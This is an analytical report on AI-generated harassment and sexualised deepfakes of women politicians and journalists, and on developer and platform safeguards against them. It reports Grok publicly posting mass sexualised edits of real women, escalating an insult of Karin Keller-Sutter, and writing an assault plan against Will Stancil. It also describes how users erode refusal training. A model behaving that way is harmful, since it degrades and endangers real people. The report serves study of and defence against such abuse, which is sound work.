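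Among women in national parliaments, ministers and party leaders were more exposed to abuse than their junior colleagues. Better-known people attract more attention of every kind, so a woman's risk rises as her career succeeds. EPRS's *Women in an artificially enhanced information space* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes sexualised attacks on visible women as attempts to undermine their credibility and deter them from taking part in public life.

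### How much of the harm comes from AI

To find out what AI adds, one has to compare what happened with what abusers would have done without it. Suppose that users get AI systems to produce *n* abusive posts about a woman, each causing harm *h*, and that a share *s* of those users would otherwise have abused her in some other way, causing harm *g* each time. Then

added harm = *n* × (*h* − *s* × *g*)

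If 100 users post AI-generated insults and 80 of them would otherwise have typed something equally hurtful themselves, AI adds the equivalent of 20 insults. AI probably adds more harm with images, because few users could make a convincing fake by hand, and the crude comment that many would have posted instead is usually less harmful than a pornographic picture. This calculation is simplified, since 100 insults in one day may hurt more than 100 times as much as one. But it shows why the number of AI-generated posts doesn't measure the harm AI caused.

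Much of the harm predates generative AI. Abuse had already led New Zealand politicians to change their lives by 2022, before chatbots came into wide use. Between 2019 and 2022 Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister, faced online vitriol at 50 to 90 times the rate of other prominent figures, according to research that Bergia and Weinberg cite. The share of women journalists who had experienced online violence also hardly changed after generative AI arrived, going from 73% in the 2020 survey to 75% in 2025, a difference that is not statistically significant.

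AI may have affected the abuse even though the figure stayed stable. Both surveys asked whether a woman had ever experienced online violence in her work, and most had by 2020, so the answers could not show whether the same women were later abused more often or more cruelly. Posetti argues that perpetrators have never been able to humiliate their targets "more easily, cheaply or quickly".

The share of women journalists who connected offline abuse with online violence doubled, from 20% of 596 in 2020 to 42% of 353 in 2025, which is the clearest sign of worsening. Posetti and colleagues found that chance was unlikely to explain the rise, but their test assumes two separate random samples, and they invited some of the 2020 respondents to answer again. A change in who responded could also have contributed, although the share with any experience of online violence barely changed, which makes a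 drastic change in respondents less likely.

AI is unlikely to be the main reason for that rise. Only 19% of the journalists knew of any AI-assisted abuse against them. Even if all of those women had suffered offline abuse solely because of it, that would account for 19 points of a rise of nearly 22, and the real share must be much smaller. The briefs point to rising authoritarianism and a backlash against women's rights, which could lead to more harassment with or without AI. This argument is weaker if some women did not recognise AI-generated abuse, and it applies less well to self-censorship, because a journalist may censor herself after seeing a deepfake of a colleague.

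#### Images

The case that AI has added a new harm is strongest for sexual images. In the audit of national parliaments, fewer than ten of the live pictures of women looked as if they might have come from ordinary photo editing. Around New Year 2026, about six months before that audit, Grok's public account posted millions of sexualised images within days, far more than people could have made by hand.

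There is much less evidence of how those images affected the women. The UN Women survey closed about six weeks before the surge, and only about 16 of the journalists who responded reported deepfakes or manipulated pictures. Neither brief compares the women in such pictures with women who suffered other abuse, so the figures for depression and self-censorship cannot be attributed to deepfakes. Researchers could fill this gap by comparing politicians and journalists whose photos Grok edited during the surge with similar women whose photos it did not edit. They could check whether the first group posted less, gave fewer interviews or left their jobs more often in the following months.

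#### Generated text

There is hardly any direct evidence of how AI-written text abuse affects women in public life. The IPU surveys recorded insults, threats and false information without separating model-written from human-written text. The UN Women question about AI combined every kind of AI-assisted abuse, and the more detailed results in the second brief concern images. A written insult probably hurts about as much whether a person or a model wrote it, so AI would add harm mainly by producing more insults or tailoring them more closely to the target.

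Chen and colleagues describe an experiment that appears to address the second possibility. They say a version of GPT-3 adapted insults to a victim's profile and increased the distress participants reported. But the reference they give leads to a different paper, by other researchers, on how well language models detect hate speech, so the claim can't be used as evidence.

That leaves individual cases. The user who had Grok insult Karin Keller-Sutter could have written something similar without it, but perhaps would not have bothered. Will Stancil, a commentator whom Grok's users targeted in July 2025, received so much violent text that one harasser could hardly have typed it all, yet he found the people who asked for it more unnerving than the replies. For him, part of the harm was learning how many strangers wanted to read about him being raped, which was visible because Grok answered them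 in public.

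## What developers can build into the model and the product

AI companies publish usage policies that list what people may not do with their products. Some also publish documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how they want their models to behave. The two can differ. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid using its services for "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Under the Model Spec, however, an explicit request can lift the default against abusing individuals. If a user asks ChatGPT for a crude roast of Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, the model may be following the Model Spec when it writes one, but the user breaks the usage policies by posting it under her holiday photos.

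### What the companies forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect in its current form on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. xAI's rules, now called SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), date from August. Google last changed its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024.

| Company | Insults and harassment | Sexual content and real people | Satire and crude humour |
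|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bans harassment, intimidation, threats and defamation | Bans non-consensual intimate content, and likenesses used without consent in ways that could pass as authentic | No exemption in the usage policy; the Model Spec allows roasts on request |
| Anthropic | Bans shaming, humiliating, bullying or harassing individuals | Bans non-consensual intimate images and all sexually explicit content | Exempts disclosed parody and satire from the ban on impersonation only |
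| Google | Bans harassment, bullying, abuse and "the insulting of others" | Bans non-consensual intimate images and sexually explicit content | May make exceptions, for example for artistic or documentary work |
| SpaceXSI (xAI) | Bans defamation, stalking and "abusive" activity; has no item on insults or harassment | Bans undressing real people or putting their likeness in a sexual context | No exemption |

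None of the four sets a separate standard for insults to public figures, although politicians normally have to put up with harsher criticism than private people. Read literally, Google's rule would forbid calling Quill a useless turnip. Google can make exceptions, and *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the current wording, mentions journalism as well as art, but a satirist cannot know in advance whether a joke qualifies. Anthropic's exemption protects someone who writes a clearly labelled parody speech in Quill's voice. It does not mention satirists who humiliate her under their own names, as much political satire sets out to do.

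xAI's rules are most specific about the kind of abuse that caused the company the most trouble. The version of January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, banned "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner". The current version also names undressing and any alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context, which would cover many of the swimwear edits that a ban on pornography might miss. Written insults get no such detail. A post like the one about Karin Keller-Sutter would clearly break the current rules only if it counted as defamatory or "abusive", and the company defines neither word.

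OpenAI has been stricter about pictures than about text. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) told users not to edit pictures of real people without their explicit consent. That would rule out even an obviously comic edit of Quill emptying a piggy bank. The general policy of November 2026 is narrower, since it prohibits likenesses that could confuse people about what is authentic.

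Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* covers a model that anyone can download. Users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, to violate the law or other people's rights. Meta usually cannot see their conversations, so it relies on them to keep to the agreement.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank, compared the policies of eight developers, looking for needless limits on lawful speech, and found the policies broad and vague (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi, 2025). Vagueness is a problem for targets of abuse as well as for satirists, because neither can tell from a word like "harassment" whether the company would act on a given post.

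### System prompts

Developers can enforce a rule for users only after someone breaks it, so they also need safeguards that act on the model's reply. The easiest to add is a sentence in the system prompt, which takes an engineer minutes and requires no retraining. It could tell the model that it may mock public figures for what they say and do, but not for their sex, body or sex life.

The main drawback of a system prompt instruction is its side effects. A badly worded instruction about women's bodies might make a model hesitate over a plain question about a minister's maternity leave. The instruction is also only one of several influences on the output, and a thread full of sexual insults pushes the model toward similar abuse. Another line in the same prompt can undo the instruction, as happened with Grok in July 2025. Companies that build on a model through an API, which lets other software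 use the model, usually write their own system prompts, so an instruction in the developer's own app doesn't protect anyone in theirs.

### Refusal training

Developers can train the model on requests paired with preferred replies. This training changes the model's weights, so its effect does not depend on anyone remembering to include an instruction in the prompt.

Examples that differ in only one respect are especially useful because they show the model where the boundary is. OpenAI publishes a pair of requests for a roommate advertisement. The model should leave out the exclusion if the user wants to exclude white people, but comply fully if the user wants to exclude parents. For politicians, a developer could pair a request for a rude joke about Quill's budget with one for a rude joke about her as a woman.

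Remarks about looks are harder to classify. OpenAI's sample roast of a professor mocks his height and hairline, which the company does not count as protected traits. By that logic, a model might mock Quill's weight or wrinkles on request, though such remarks are a common way of belittling women in politics. Anthropic comes closer to covering these remarks because it bans shaming or critiquing people's bodies for their size or shape.

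OpenAI also makes an exception for text that the user supplies, because the user already has it. Its models should generally translate, paraphrase or reformat such text even if it is objectionable, as long as they add nothing objectionable of their own. That makes sense in a private chat, where Quill's assistant might need a threat translated for the police. It makes much less sense for a reply bot, which would post the text to a new audience under its own name. A developer that runs both kinds of product needs a different rule for each.

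Training takes longer than editing a prompt, and too many examples of refusal make the model refuse satire too. Training also fails when users switch to an unfamiliar style or keep asking, as Grok and other models have already shown. OpenAI rightly treats disallowed content in another language or in code as the same content, but the model still has to recognise it.

#### What tests have measured

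Published measurements provide little evidence of how reliably trained models resist requests to harass a named person. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of harmful text and language models. Most concerned slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label. Harassment had received less attention, although it is common.

Two evaluations check models against their developers' own rules. *SpecEval* (2025) used 2,360 prompts based on the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, collected replies from 16 models, and had language models judge whether the replies complied. It also identified rules whose exact wording might be the problem. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own suite, Model Spec Evals, and reported broad improvement over time, though it attributed a small part of this to judging older models by newer rules. The suite tests as many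 rules as possible with a few examples each, which is a reasonable way to find gaps but cannot measure how often a model would write a sexist roast.

To test for excessive refusals, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4. The models refused less often than those in a similar exercise in 2024, and those from xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral were the most permissive. All except DeepSeek's wrote abstract arguments more readily than social media posts. This is some evidence that models can adjust to how a text is likely to be used, which matters for roasts that users intend to publish.

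Grok 4 ranked first in the study for "free-speech culture". The prompts covered subjects such as elections and human rights, not insults to individuals, and the researchers accessed the models through APIs, so the ranking does not describe the @grok account. A low refusal rate on its own also does not distinguish a model that allows harsh criticism but refuses degrading content from one that allows nearly anything.

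### Classifiers for requests and replies

A request classifier receives the user's message and, ideally, the earlier turns and the thread. It returns a score for each category, for example 0.82 for harassment, and the product blocks the request if a score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold stops more abuse but also more legitimate requests. The check adds a little delay and computation to every message.

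A classifier that reads only the user's request can miss a request for a roast, because the hostile words may first appear in the reply. An output classifier reads the reply, so it can block a sexual insult however the request was worded. It has more trouble with a made-up bribery claim, because a sentence such as "Quill took a bank's money" looks the same whether it is true or false. Checking the claim requires a search of reliable sources.

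Output checks are hard to run in a private chat, where people expect to see the reply as the model writes it. The product must either hold back the whole reply or risk cutting it off after the user has read the first insult. A bot that replies in public threads posts its text all at once, and a few seconds' delay hardly matters there. The developer can therefore check every public reply in full before posting it and apply a stricter threshold than in private chats.

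A classifier's results also depend on how its labels are defined. Some of the definitions that Zhang and colleagues collected treat any personal attack as harassment, while those from Meta and X cover hostility based on traits such as race or disability. A classifier built on the broader definition would flag the turnip insult, while one built on the narrower definition would miss it but might still catch a sexist slur, if its list of traits included sex. Two companies' "harassment" scores could therefore measure quite different things.

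Abuse that relies on implication is a problem under either definition. "Quill should ask her husband to check the sums" contains no slur, obscenity or sexual word, so someone has to know the stereotype to see the insult.

Developers usually combine several safeguards, which OpenAI calls defence in depth. Suppose that, tested alone on abusive requests, a request classifier misses 30%, the model answers 10%, and an output classifier would miss 20% of the replies. If these failures are independent, the share that gets through is

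0.3 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.006

or 60 in every 10,000. But they may not be independent. If the same regional slang confuses all three, as many as 10% of the requests could succeed, which is 1,000 in 10,000. Adding another classifier trained on the same English examples would then help much less than adding examples in the missing dialect.

### Blocking names or judging what a reply contains

After a scandal, a developer may want to block the target's name. This is easy to build, because the software only has to refuse requests that contain a given name, such as "Marta Quill".

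Such a block would have missed the request about Keller-Sutter, which identified her by her office and initials. The developer can add known nicknames to the list, but users can invent new ones faster than anyone can collect them, and a pair of initials matches many other people and things. The block also stops a pensioner who asks how Quill's budget affects pensions, a reporter who wants a summary of her speech, and anyone asking about another person called Marta Quill. During an election, it could prevent voters from asking about the candidates who receive the most abuse. X's temporary block on searches for Taylor Swift also stopped legitimate searches.

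Checking the content of the reply avoids many of the problems of filtering by a list of names. The classifier has to determine whether the text attacks an identifiable person, and whether it attacks her conduct or her sex. It would allow "Quill's budget is a disgrace" but block a sexual remark about "the finance minister", even if her name never appears. This method also covers people no one would have thought to list, such as a village councillor.

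A classifier that judges content is slower than a filter based on names, and its mistakes are subtler. It needs the surrounding text to distinguish an insult from a news report that quotes one, and it may miss the joke about Quill's husband. Because abuse makes up a small share of what people ask chatbots, even an accurate classifier can flag many harmless replies. For public replies about politicians, though, content is a better basis for a decision than names, which are useful at most for sending a doubtful reply for a closer check.

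### Checking for real faces

Image tools can compare faces as well as words. A face-recognition model converts each face into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its features. If **a** and **b** are the embeddings of two photos, a common measure of their similarity is

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The similarity is close to 1 when the lists point in nearly the same direction. The software treats the faces as the same person if the similarity is above a threshold. It rejects people who have grown a beard if the threshold is too high, and accepts their siblings if it is too low.

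Meta's *AI Verification Terms* (2025) describe a check of this kind for people who want AI pictures of themselves. The user takes live photos during setup, and Meta compares later uploads with them to confirm they show the same person. Meta says it deletes the embeddings within seconds. It presents the check as part of a feature for improving users' own pictures, but a developer could also use the technique as a safeguard, by refusing to put anyone in swimwear whose face does not match the account holder's. That would protect every woman, famous or not, without a list of names. It would also block a couple's holiday picture in swimwear unless both of them had verified their faces.

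Developers can instead compare uploads with a stored collection of politicians' and performers' faces. This leaves ordinary users alone, but it protects only the people in the collection and requires the company to keep biometric data on them. OpenAI forbids its users from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, so a developer would presumably want consent from the politicians and performers too.

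Checking uploads doesn't help when the model has learned a famous face and can draw it without a photo, so the developer also has to check the finished picture. Even a perfect face match only identifies the person, so the product still needs a rule about how it may depict them. xAI's January 2026 measure targeted edits of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026), so it did not cover leotards.

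### Account penalties

All these safeguards treat each request separately, whereas account penalties depend on what a person has asked for over time. Penalties include warnings, limits on use and bans. Google's help page *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which is separate from the policy of nearly the same name, describes the usual procedure. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, and Google notifies the user of a confirmed violation. Repeated violations may lead to restrictions on the AI product or the whole Google account. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal. In *Our commitment to community safety*, OpenAI says it revokes access when it detects attempts to use its tools to plan violence. One would hope for the same response to the user who asked Grok for a plan to break into Will Stancil's home.

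A few people caused much of the harm from Grok's sexualised edits in early 2026, and penalties can work well in such cases. But a penalty comes after the abuse, by which time a reply bot may have published it. Anthropic forbids banned users from opening another account, but someone who has already broken its rules may well break this one too.

Reviewers also intrude on users' privacy by reading their conversations, and they can misjudge what they read. A politician's assistant who pastes 40 obscene messages into a chatbot to sort them for a lawyer may look like a prolific abuser. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this by stating that a blocked output "does not by itself indicate a violation".

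The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of how seriously it takes harassment. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to the January edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The July edition reports 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many. These totals cover violations of any of Anthropic's terms, including its rules on which countries it serves, so the rise may have little or nothing to do with abuse of individuals.

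### Partial answers

Many requests for abuse also contain something legitimate. If a user asks for a filthy, sexist roast of Quill over her budget, a flat refusal rejects the political complaint along with the sexism. The model can instead give a partial answer that leaves out the sexism and keeps the rest. It might say briefly that it will stick to her record, then offer something like "Quill balanced the budget the way a toddler carries soup, and pensioners are mopping it up."

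OpenAI's published examples follow this approach. In one, the model writes a roommate advertisement but leaves out the racial exclusion, and the advertisement still serves its purpose. In another, a user wants ideas for taunting a schoolmate for being gay. Those taunts have no purpose beyond demeaning the schoolmate, so the model has to propose a different activity. It declines and offers to help with jokes that put nobody down.

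The same distinction applies to politicians. If a user asks for a sexual insult about Quill and mentions no policy, a short refusal is better, because nothing remains of the request once the insult is removed. If the model offered an attack on her budget instead, it would be volunteering political criticism nobody had requested and still helping someone whose only evident aim was to hurt her. Under OpenAI's rules, the model also should not question users about their intentions to decide whether to comply, so it has to rely on what the request contains.

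A partial answer is safer if it uses only information that the user supplied or a search confirms. If the model knows little about Quill's record, it may invent a scandal to joke about, and an invented bribe could harm her more than the vulgarity it replaced. The sexism can also return over several turns, when the user accepts the budget joke and then asks for it to be "more personal". In the Keller-Sutter exchange, Grok supplied the whole insult rather than a partial answer, and then offered a worse one.

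It is not known whether partial answers satisfy people who ask for abusive output or encourage them to push for more. A developer could test this by giving some users partial answers and others flat refusals, then comparing how often each group tries again.

### Open-weight models

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. A user who does this writes the system prompt, decides whether to install a classifier, and has no account for the developer to suspend.

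A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but the user can weaken it by training the model further on examples of compliance or by altering the weights directly. Meta provides an email address for reporting people who break the Llama rules. Even if a report leads Meta to the right person, Meta cannot take back the copy on that person's computer.

Before release, a developer can filter sexually abusive content out of the training data or try to remove the model's ability to produce it. The experiment in which researchers removed a small set of weights behind many kinds of harmful output is encouraging, because a missing ability is harder to unlock than one the model has been trained to withhold. Users could still try to train the ability back in, using the many examples on the web.

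Open-weight models aren't necessarily permissive by default. In tests by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Meta's Llama 4 was among the most permissive models and Alibaba's Qwen3 was the most restrictive on sensitive subjects, though both are open-weight. Many users never change the defaults. Companies that host such models for the public can also add their own classifiers and penalties. Anyone who uses a downloaded model to insult a minister must still publish the output somewhere to reach an audience.

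### A matched test before release

A developer can check whether its safeguards protect women and men equally by sending the model requests that differ only in the target's sex. For example, it could invent ten pairs of ministers, such as Marta and Martin Quill, and give both members of each pair the same biography apart from names and pronouns. It could then write 20 requests of varying severity and send the model each one once per minister, which makes 200 requests about women and 200 about men.

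Suppose the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 200 | 200 |
| Answered | 60 | 50 |
| Answered, as a share of requests | 30% | 25% |
| Sexualised answers | 36 | 5 |
| Sexualised, as a share of answers | 60% | 10% |
| Sexualised, as a share of requests | 18% | 2.5% |

Requests about women led to sexualised abuse more than seven times as often as requests about men. If all the results were independent, chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests. A developer who looked only at refusals would miss it, because the model refused 70% of requests about women and 75% of those about men. With 200 requests for each sex, a gap that small would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

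The results are not quite independent, because one badly handled wording may fail for all ten women. The tester should therefore also compare the results by wording. If nearly all of the 36 failures came from four of the 20 requests, the developer has a narrow fault to repair. If the failures came from most of the requests, the model probably has a general tendency to sexualise women.

Refusal rates can also make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose the developer teaches the model to give partial answers, and it now answers 120 of the 200 requests about women, with 4 sexualised answers. Sexualised answers have fallen from 18% to 2% of requests, but a safety score that counts only refusals would get worse, because refusals have fallen from 70% to 40%.

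Invented ministers allow a controlled comparison but don't test what the model has learned about real ones, so a second round should use matched pairs of real politicians. Both rounds should include some requests for harsh criticism without sexism. If the model refuses these more often for women, that is also a fault, because it shields women in office from scrutiny that men receive. The raters need a written definition of "sexualised". Removing names and pronouns will not always hide the target's sex from them, since the insults themselves may reveal it.

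The tester should run the whole test on the model alone, on the model with the classifiers, and on the finished product with its real system prompt, because a good result in the laboratory may not predict how the reply bot behaves. Even if none of 200 replies is sexualised, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%, by a standard rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. At that rate, a public bot that received 10,000 such requests would post about 150 abusive replies.

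Outside researchers could run the same test, but the companies' terms may restrict them. OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing". SpaceXSI lets only official testers, or people with its written consent, circumvent its safeguards, and Anthropic also requires authorisation for that. A plain request for a roast doesn't circumvent safeguards, so SpaceXSI's and Anthropic's rules might not apply to a matched test. OpenAI's probably would, and a researcher who tested without permission could lose access before finishing.

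## What platforms can do when abuse is published

A reply bot that produces 150 insults publishes all of them under its own account, often in a thread where the target and her followers can read them, whereas a chatbot used in private shows them only to the people who asked for them.

Copying a private chatbot's text into a post takes only a few seconds, but it gives the user a chance to reconsider. It also puts the user's name on the post, so other people know which account to block or report. When a user tags a reply bot instead, the bot posts the insult, and the user's own post may contain nothing worse than the word "roast". The request is also public, so anyone who likes the result can copy the request's wording.

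Public generation can also produce very large numbers of posts. Genevieve Oh, whose count of sexualised images was among the highest for January 2026, found that Grok's account posted about 6,700 of them an hour over 24 hours. Fortune (2026) reported that five leading deepfake websites averaged 79 an hour in the same period.

### How far a bot's replies travel

Most of Grok's replies reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) collected 169,137 requests to Grok on X, along with Grok's replies, from March to May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads. The median Grok reply got 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) gathered 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025, and found that Grok's posts drew 37.5% fewer replies than human posts in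 the same conversation.

Some replies get far more attention. The average Grok reply in the *@GrokSet* data had 39 likes, while the median in the other sample was zero. The samples differ, but a gap that wide suggests that a few replies reach large audiences while most reach almost nobody. Even 44 views can be enough to do harm. If the reply appears under a post by Marta Quill, the fictional finance minister, Quill may see it, and a hundred such insults could fill her notifications even if few other people see them.

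Both studies found little abuse. A language model classed 0.4% of the requests in Bobek and colleagues' sample as harassment. That probably understates prompted abuse, because the model classed another 9.9% as humour, a category that included roasts. In Migliarini and colleagues' larger dataset, an automated detector flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. It flagged none as a threat, although the study period includes the day when Grok wrote a plan to assault Will Stancil. Migliarini and colleagues treat their rate as a lower bound because they sampled only some conversations and could not collect posts that X had already removed.

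### Controls over what the bot publishes

A platform can keep its chatbot out of public threads. Bobek and colleagues note that Meta AI on Instagram, for example, answers people in private. A platform that wants a public bot could send crude answers only to the person who asked, but no platform appears to have published results from testing this. Such a rule would spare bystanders, and often the target, from seeing the abuse, but it would not stop a determined user from posting it. The Swiss user probably got the insults about Karin Keller-Sutter in a private chat and then posted them.

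Platforms can also hold replies about named people until a classifier or a moderator has checked them. xAI said in July 2025 that it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posts, but gave no figures. For images, Fontana and colleagues recommend checking the original photo, the request and the result together. Users already wait for Grok's public replies. The median response time in 2025 was 2.7 minutes, and the median request came five hours after the thread began.

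Having moderators check flagged replies before publication takes more work than blocking them automatically. Suppose Grok receives 60,000 requests a day, which is roughly how many conversations Fontana and colleagues collected daily, though the real total is higher. Suppose 0.4% of the replies are harassing, and a classifier catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. Moderators would receive about 3,200 replies a day, of which 216 would be harassing. At a minute each, that is 53 hours of work, enough for about seven people. False alarms would do less damage than under automatic blocking, because harmless replies would only be delayed. But the moderators would never see the 24 harassing replies that the classifier missed, and they might approve a made-up bribery claim that sounded plausible.

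#### Opting out

X has a setting that stops Grok from editing a picture a user uploads. X had not announced it, and users noticed it after the scandal of January 2026, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*. Social Media Today found it in the upload menu for new posts. A setting that people have to discover for themselves will protect few of them, and because they choose it while uploading, it may not cover older pictures. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, told Fortune that users had turned images on her X profile into explicit ones. The setting also would not help a minister whose photo a newspaper had posted, and a user could presumably save a protected picture and upload it again.

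For written replies, X offers general tools such as muting, but muting an account hides its posts only from the person who mutes it. Quill would need a setting that keeps the bot from replying in her threads. X's *Automation rules* (2026) require something similar of other companies, whose bots must offer an easy way to opt out of automated replies and mentions. Even if such an opt-out worked perfectly, users could still tag the bot in a different thread.

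#### Limits, labels and records

A platform can limit how many abusive requests one account makes. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, 170 of the 839 accounts had more than one confirmed case of sexualising someone, and those accounts produced 56% of all the cases. If X had stopped every account after its first case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases (45%). The number prevented might be larger in reality, because the researchers saw only a sample of what each account requested.

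A limit on each account's requests fails when many accounts target the same person. Stancil counted hundreds of violent requests in one day, and a limit on hostile requests about the same person would have slowed them even if each came from a different account. But it would do little about abuse spread over many targets. Billie Eilish and Sydney Sweeney, the people named most often in the *Bunny Suit* study, each appeared in only 28 conversations. No platform appears to have published a limit on requests per target.

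Labels are easy to add, and they help most when people could mistake a picture for a real one. X's *Developer Agreement* requires other companies to label automated accounts, and X reserves the right to label posts that contain synthetic or manipulated media. But a label does not make a sexual insult less insulting, and it can disappear when someone copies the text or crops a screenshot.

A record that links each request to its user and output helps a platform handle reports and find repeat offenders, though it does not prevent abuse by itself. With a reply bot, part of this record is public because the reply appears under the request, but it can be lost. Fontana and colleagues could no longer retrieve the images for 1,436 of 51,477 conversations, perhaps because users had deleted them or X had removed them. X evidently keeps some records of its own. Masnick and Bode, who write for the blog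 Techdirt, say that X's reports to an American child protection centre have contributed to the arrest of people who used Grok to make sexual images of children.

Outsiders have much less access. In late 2025, the Delft researchers used a procedure set up by EU law to ask X for data to study Grok's risks, and the company refused. Platforms have good reasons to restrict access to such records and eventually delete them, since most concern people who asked harmless questions. A record also identifies only an account, which may not carry its owner's real name.

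### Whether X's rules cover Grok

If Quill reports a post by @grok, a moderator has to decide which rule it breaks. X's *Abuse and Harassment* (2024) prohibits content that "harasses, shames, or degrades others", but does not mention AI. X's automation rules fill most of this gap by making all automated activity subject to the X Rules, but they do not mention Grok, and X wrote them mainly for outside developers.

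The table applies both sets of rules to a vulgar, sexual insult that Grok posts about Quill because a user asked for it.

| Rule | Source | How it fits the case |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious, unreciprocated targeting of a person | Abuse policy | The reply targets Quill, but the malice is the user's |
| No content that sexualises a person without consent | Abuse policy | Fits, whoever wrote the post |
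| Action against insults and profanity, but not in every instance | Abuse policy | Leaves the merely vulgar part to X's discretion |
| No encouraging others to harass someone | Abuse policy | Could apply to the user, if a bot counts as one of the "others" |
| No automated replies or mentions with profanity unless the recipient has signalled a wish for it | Automation rules | The user wanted it; Quill did not, so the reply breaks the rule if it mentions her account |
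| No AI reply bot without X's written approval | Automation rules | Hardly a check on Grok, since X and Grok's developer belong to the same company |

The abuse policy is therefore worded broadly enough to cover much of what Grok posts. X deleted some of Grok's posts in March 2026, which is consistent with that reading, though the company could have had other reasons. Neither set of rules specifies what happens when X's own bot breaks them. X can temporarily stop a person from posting by putting their account in read-only mode. The equivalent for Grok would be to switch it off until engineers had fixed it.

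X's published figures do not show how it applies the policy to Grok. For the second half of 2024, X's *Global Transparency Report* lists 937,892 suspensions and 1,489,317 posts removed or labelled for abuse and harassment. Social Media Today noted that the number of posts had fallen by 43% from the previous six months, but suspensions by only 15%, and suggested that X might have become more lenient. Less abuse or poorer detection could also explain the drop. These figures predate March 2025, when users began tagging Grok in public threads. Later reports in the same format would not identify Grok's posts either, because the table sorts actions by policy, not by who wrote the post.

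EU law also requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. In its August 2025 assessment, X (2025) wrote that all products go through safety checks before launch and that its controls reduce most risks to a low or medium level. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that none of X's three annual reports mentions Grok, and argues that X should have included it because it is either part of X's service or a related system. The period covered by the 2025 assessment ended just before Grok's antisemitic posts of July. But by 30 June, when it ended, Grok had been replying in public for almost four months, and users were already asking it to put women in bikinis. The European Commission is investigating whether X properly assessed Grok's features before launching them.

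### What happens after a report

Anyone can report abuse on X, so Quill's assistant or a stranger could do it for her. But X sometimes needs to hear from the target before it acts, because friends may insult each other for fun. This precaution makes less sense when a bot has insulted a minister at a stranger's request, and it means she has to deal with the post herself.

When someone reports illegal content on X, moderators first check the post against X's own rules and then, if it does not break them, against local law. They can pass difficult cases to specialists and lawyers. X's *DSA Transparency Report* lists 1,275 people in content moderation worldwide. Of these, 1,117 work primarily in English, 69 in German and one in Italian. Another 71 have German as a secondary language and two have Italian. The post about Keller-Sutter would probably have reached someone who could read it, but an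 insult in Italian, also a Swiss national language, might have had to wait for someone who could.

By comparison, the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. Each additional member might have spared the moderators many reports.

According to X's *California Terms of Service Report*, X can leave a post up, restrict its reach or remove it. Restriction may take the post out of search results and recommendations, or move it down among the replies. That could matter for a popular post, but a typical Grok reply has few viewers, and the people most likely to see it are already reading Quill's thread.

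X has been slow to remove sexual images. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which Qiwei and colleagues reported images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, but it promptly removed those reported for copyright violations. X was therefore able to act quickly. The audit predates Grok's image edits, and X may have improved its procedure since.

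#### Copies, variants and the person who asked

After X removes a post, it still has to find copies. It compares uploads with hashes of known child abuse images. For terrorist content, it combines hashes with other signals to stop people from resharing removed material and to find returning offenders, according to X's *TERREG Report 2025*.

Hash matching misses new edits of the same photo, but a platform that runs its own bot can find those too. If the platform records which photo each output came from, it can look up every picture that Grok made from Quill's press portrait, however different they look. For text, it could find reworded versions of an insult by comparing embeddings, which represent meaning. This would also find news reports that quote the insult, so a moderator would have to check the matches. These methods would not find copies shared on WhatsApp.

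A user who requests abuse from Grok may escape a penalty because Grok posted it. Musk warned in January 2026 that people who used Grok to make illegal images would "suffer consequences", and in July xAI sued a user over sexual images of children, Masnick and Bode reported. X does not appear to have published how often it penalises users for written abuse they requested from Grok. Platforms could reasonably treat someone who asks for a sexist insult and gets it much like someone who types one. If a user asks for a joke about the budget and Grok adds the sexism, the user should not receive the same penalty. Moderators need to see the request as well as the reply to tell these cases apart.

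### How Meta treats public figures

Unlike X's abuse policy, Meta's harassment rules give private individuals more protection from insults than they give public figures, so that people can criticise those in the news. They ban some severe attacks whoever the target is. In July 2024 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, considered whether sexualised AI images counted as such attacks. It reviewed two images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one.

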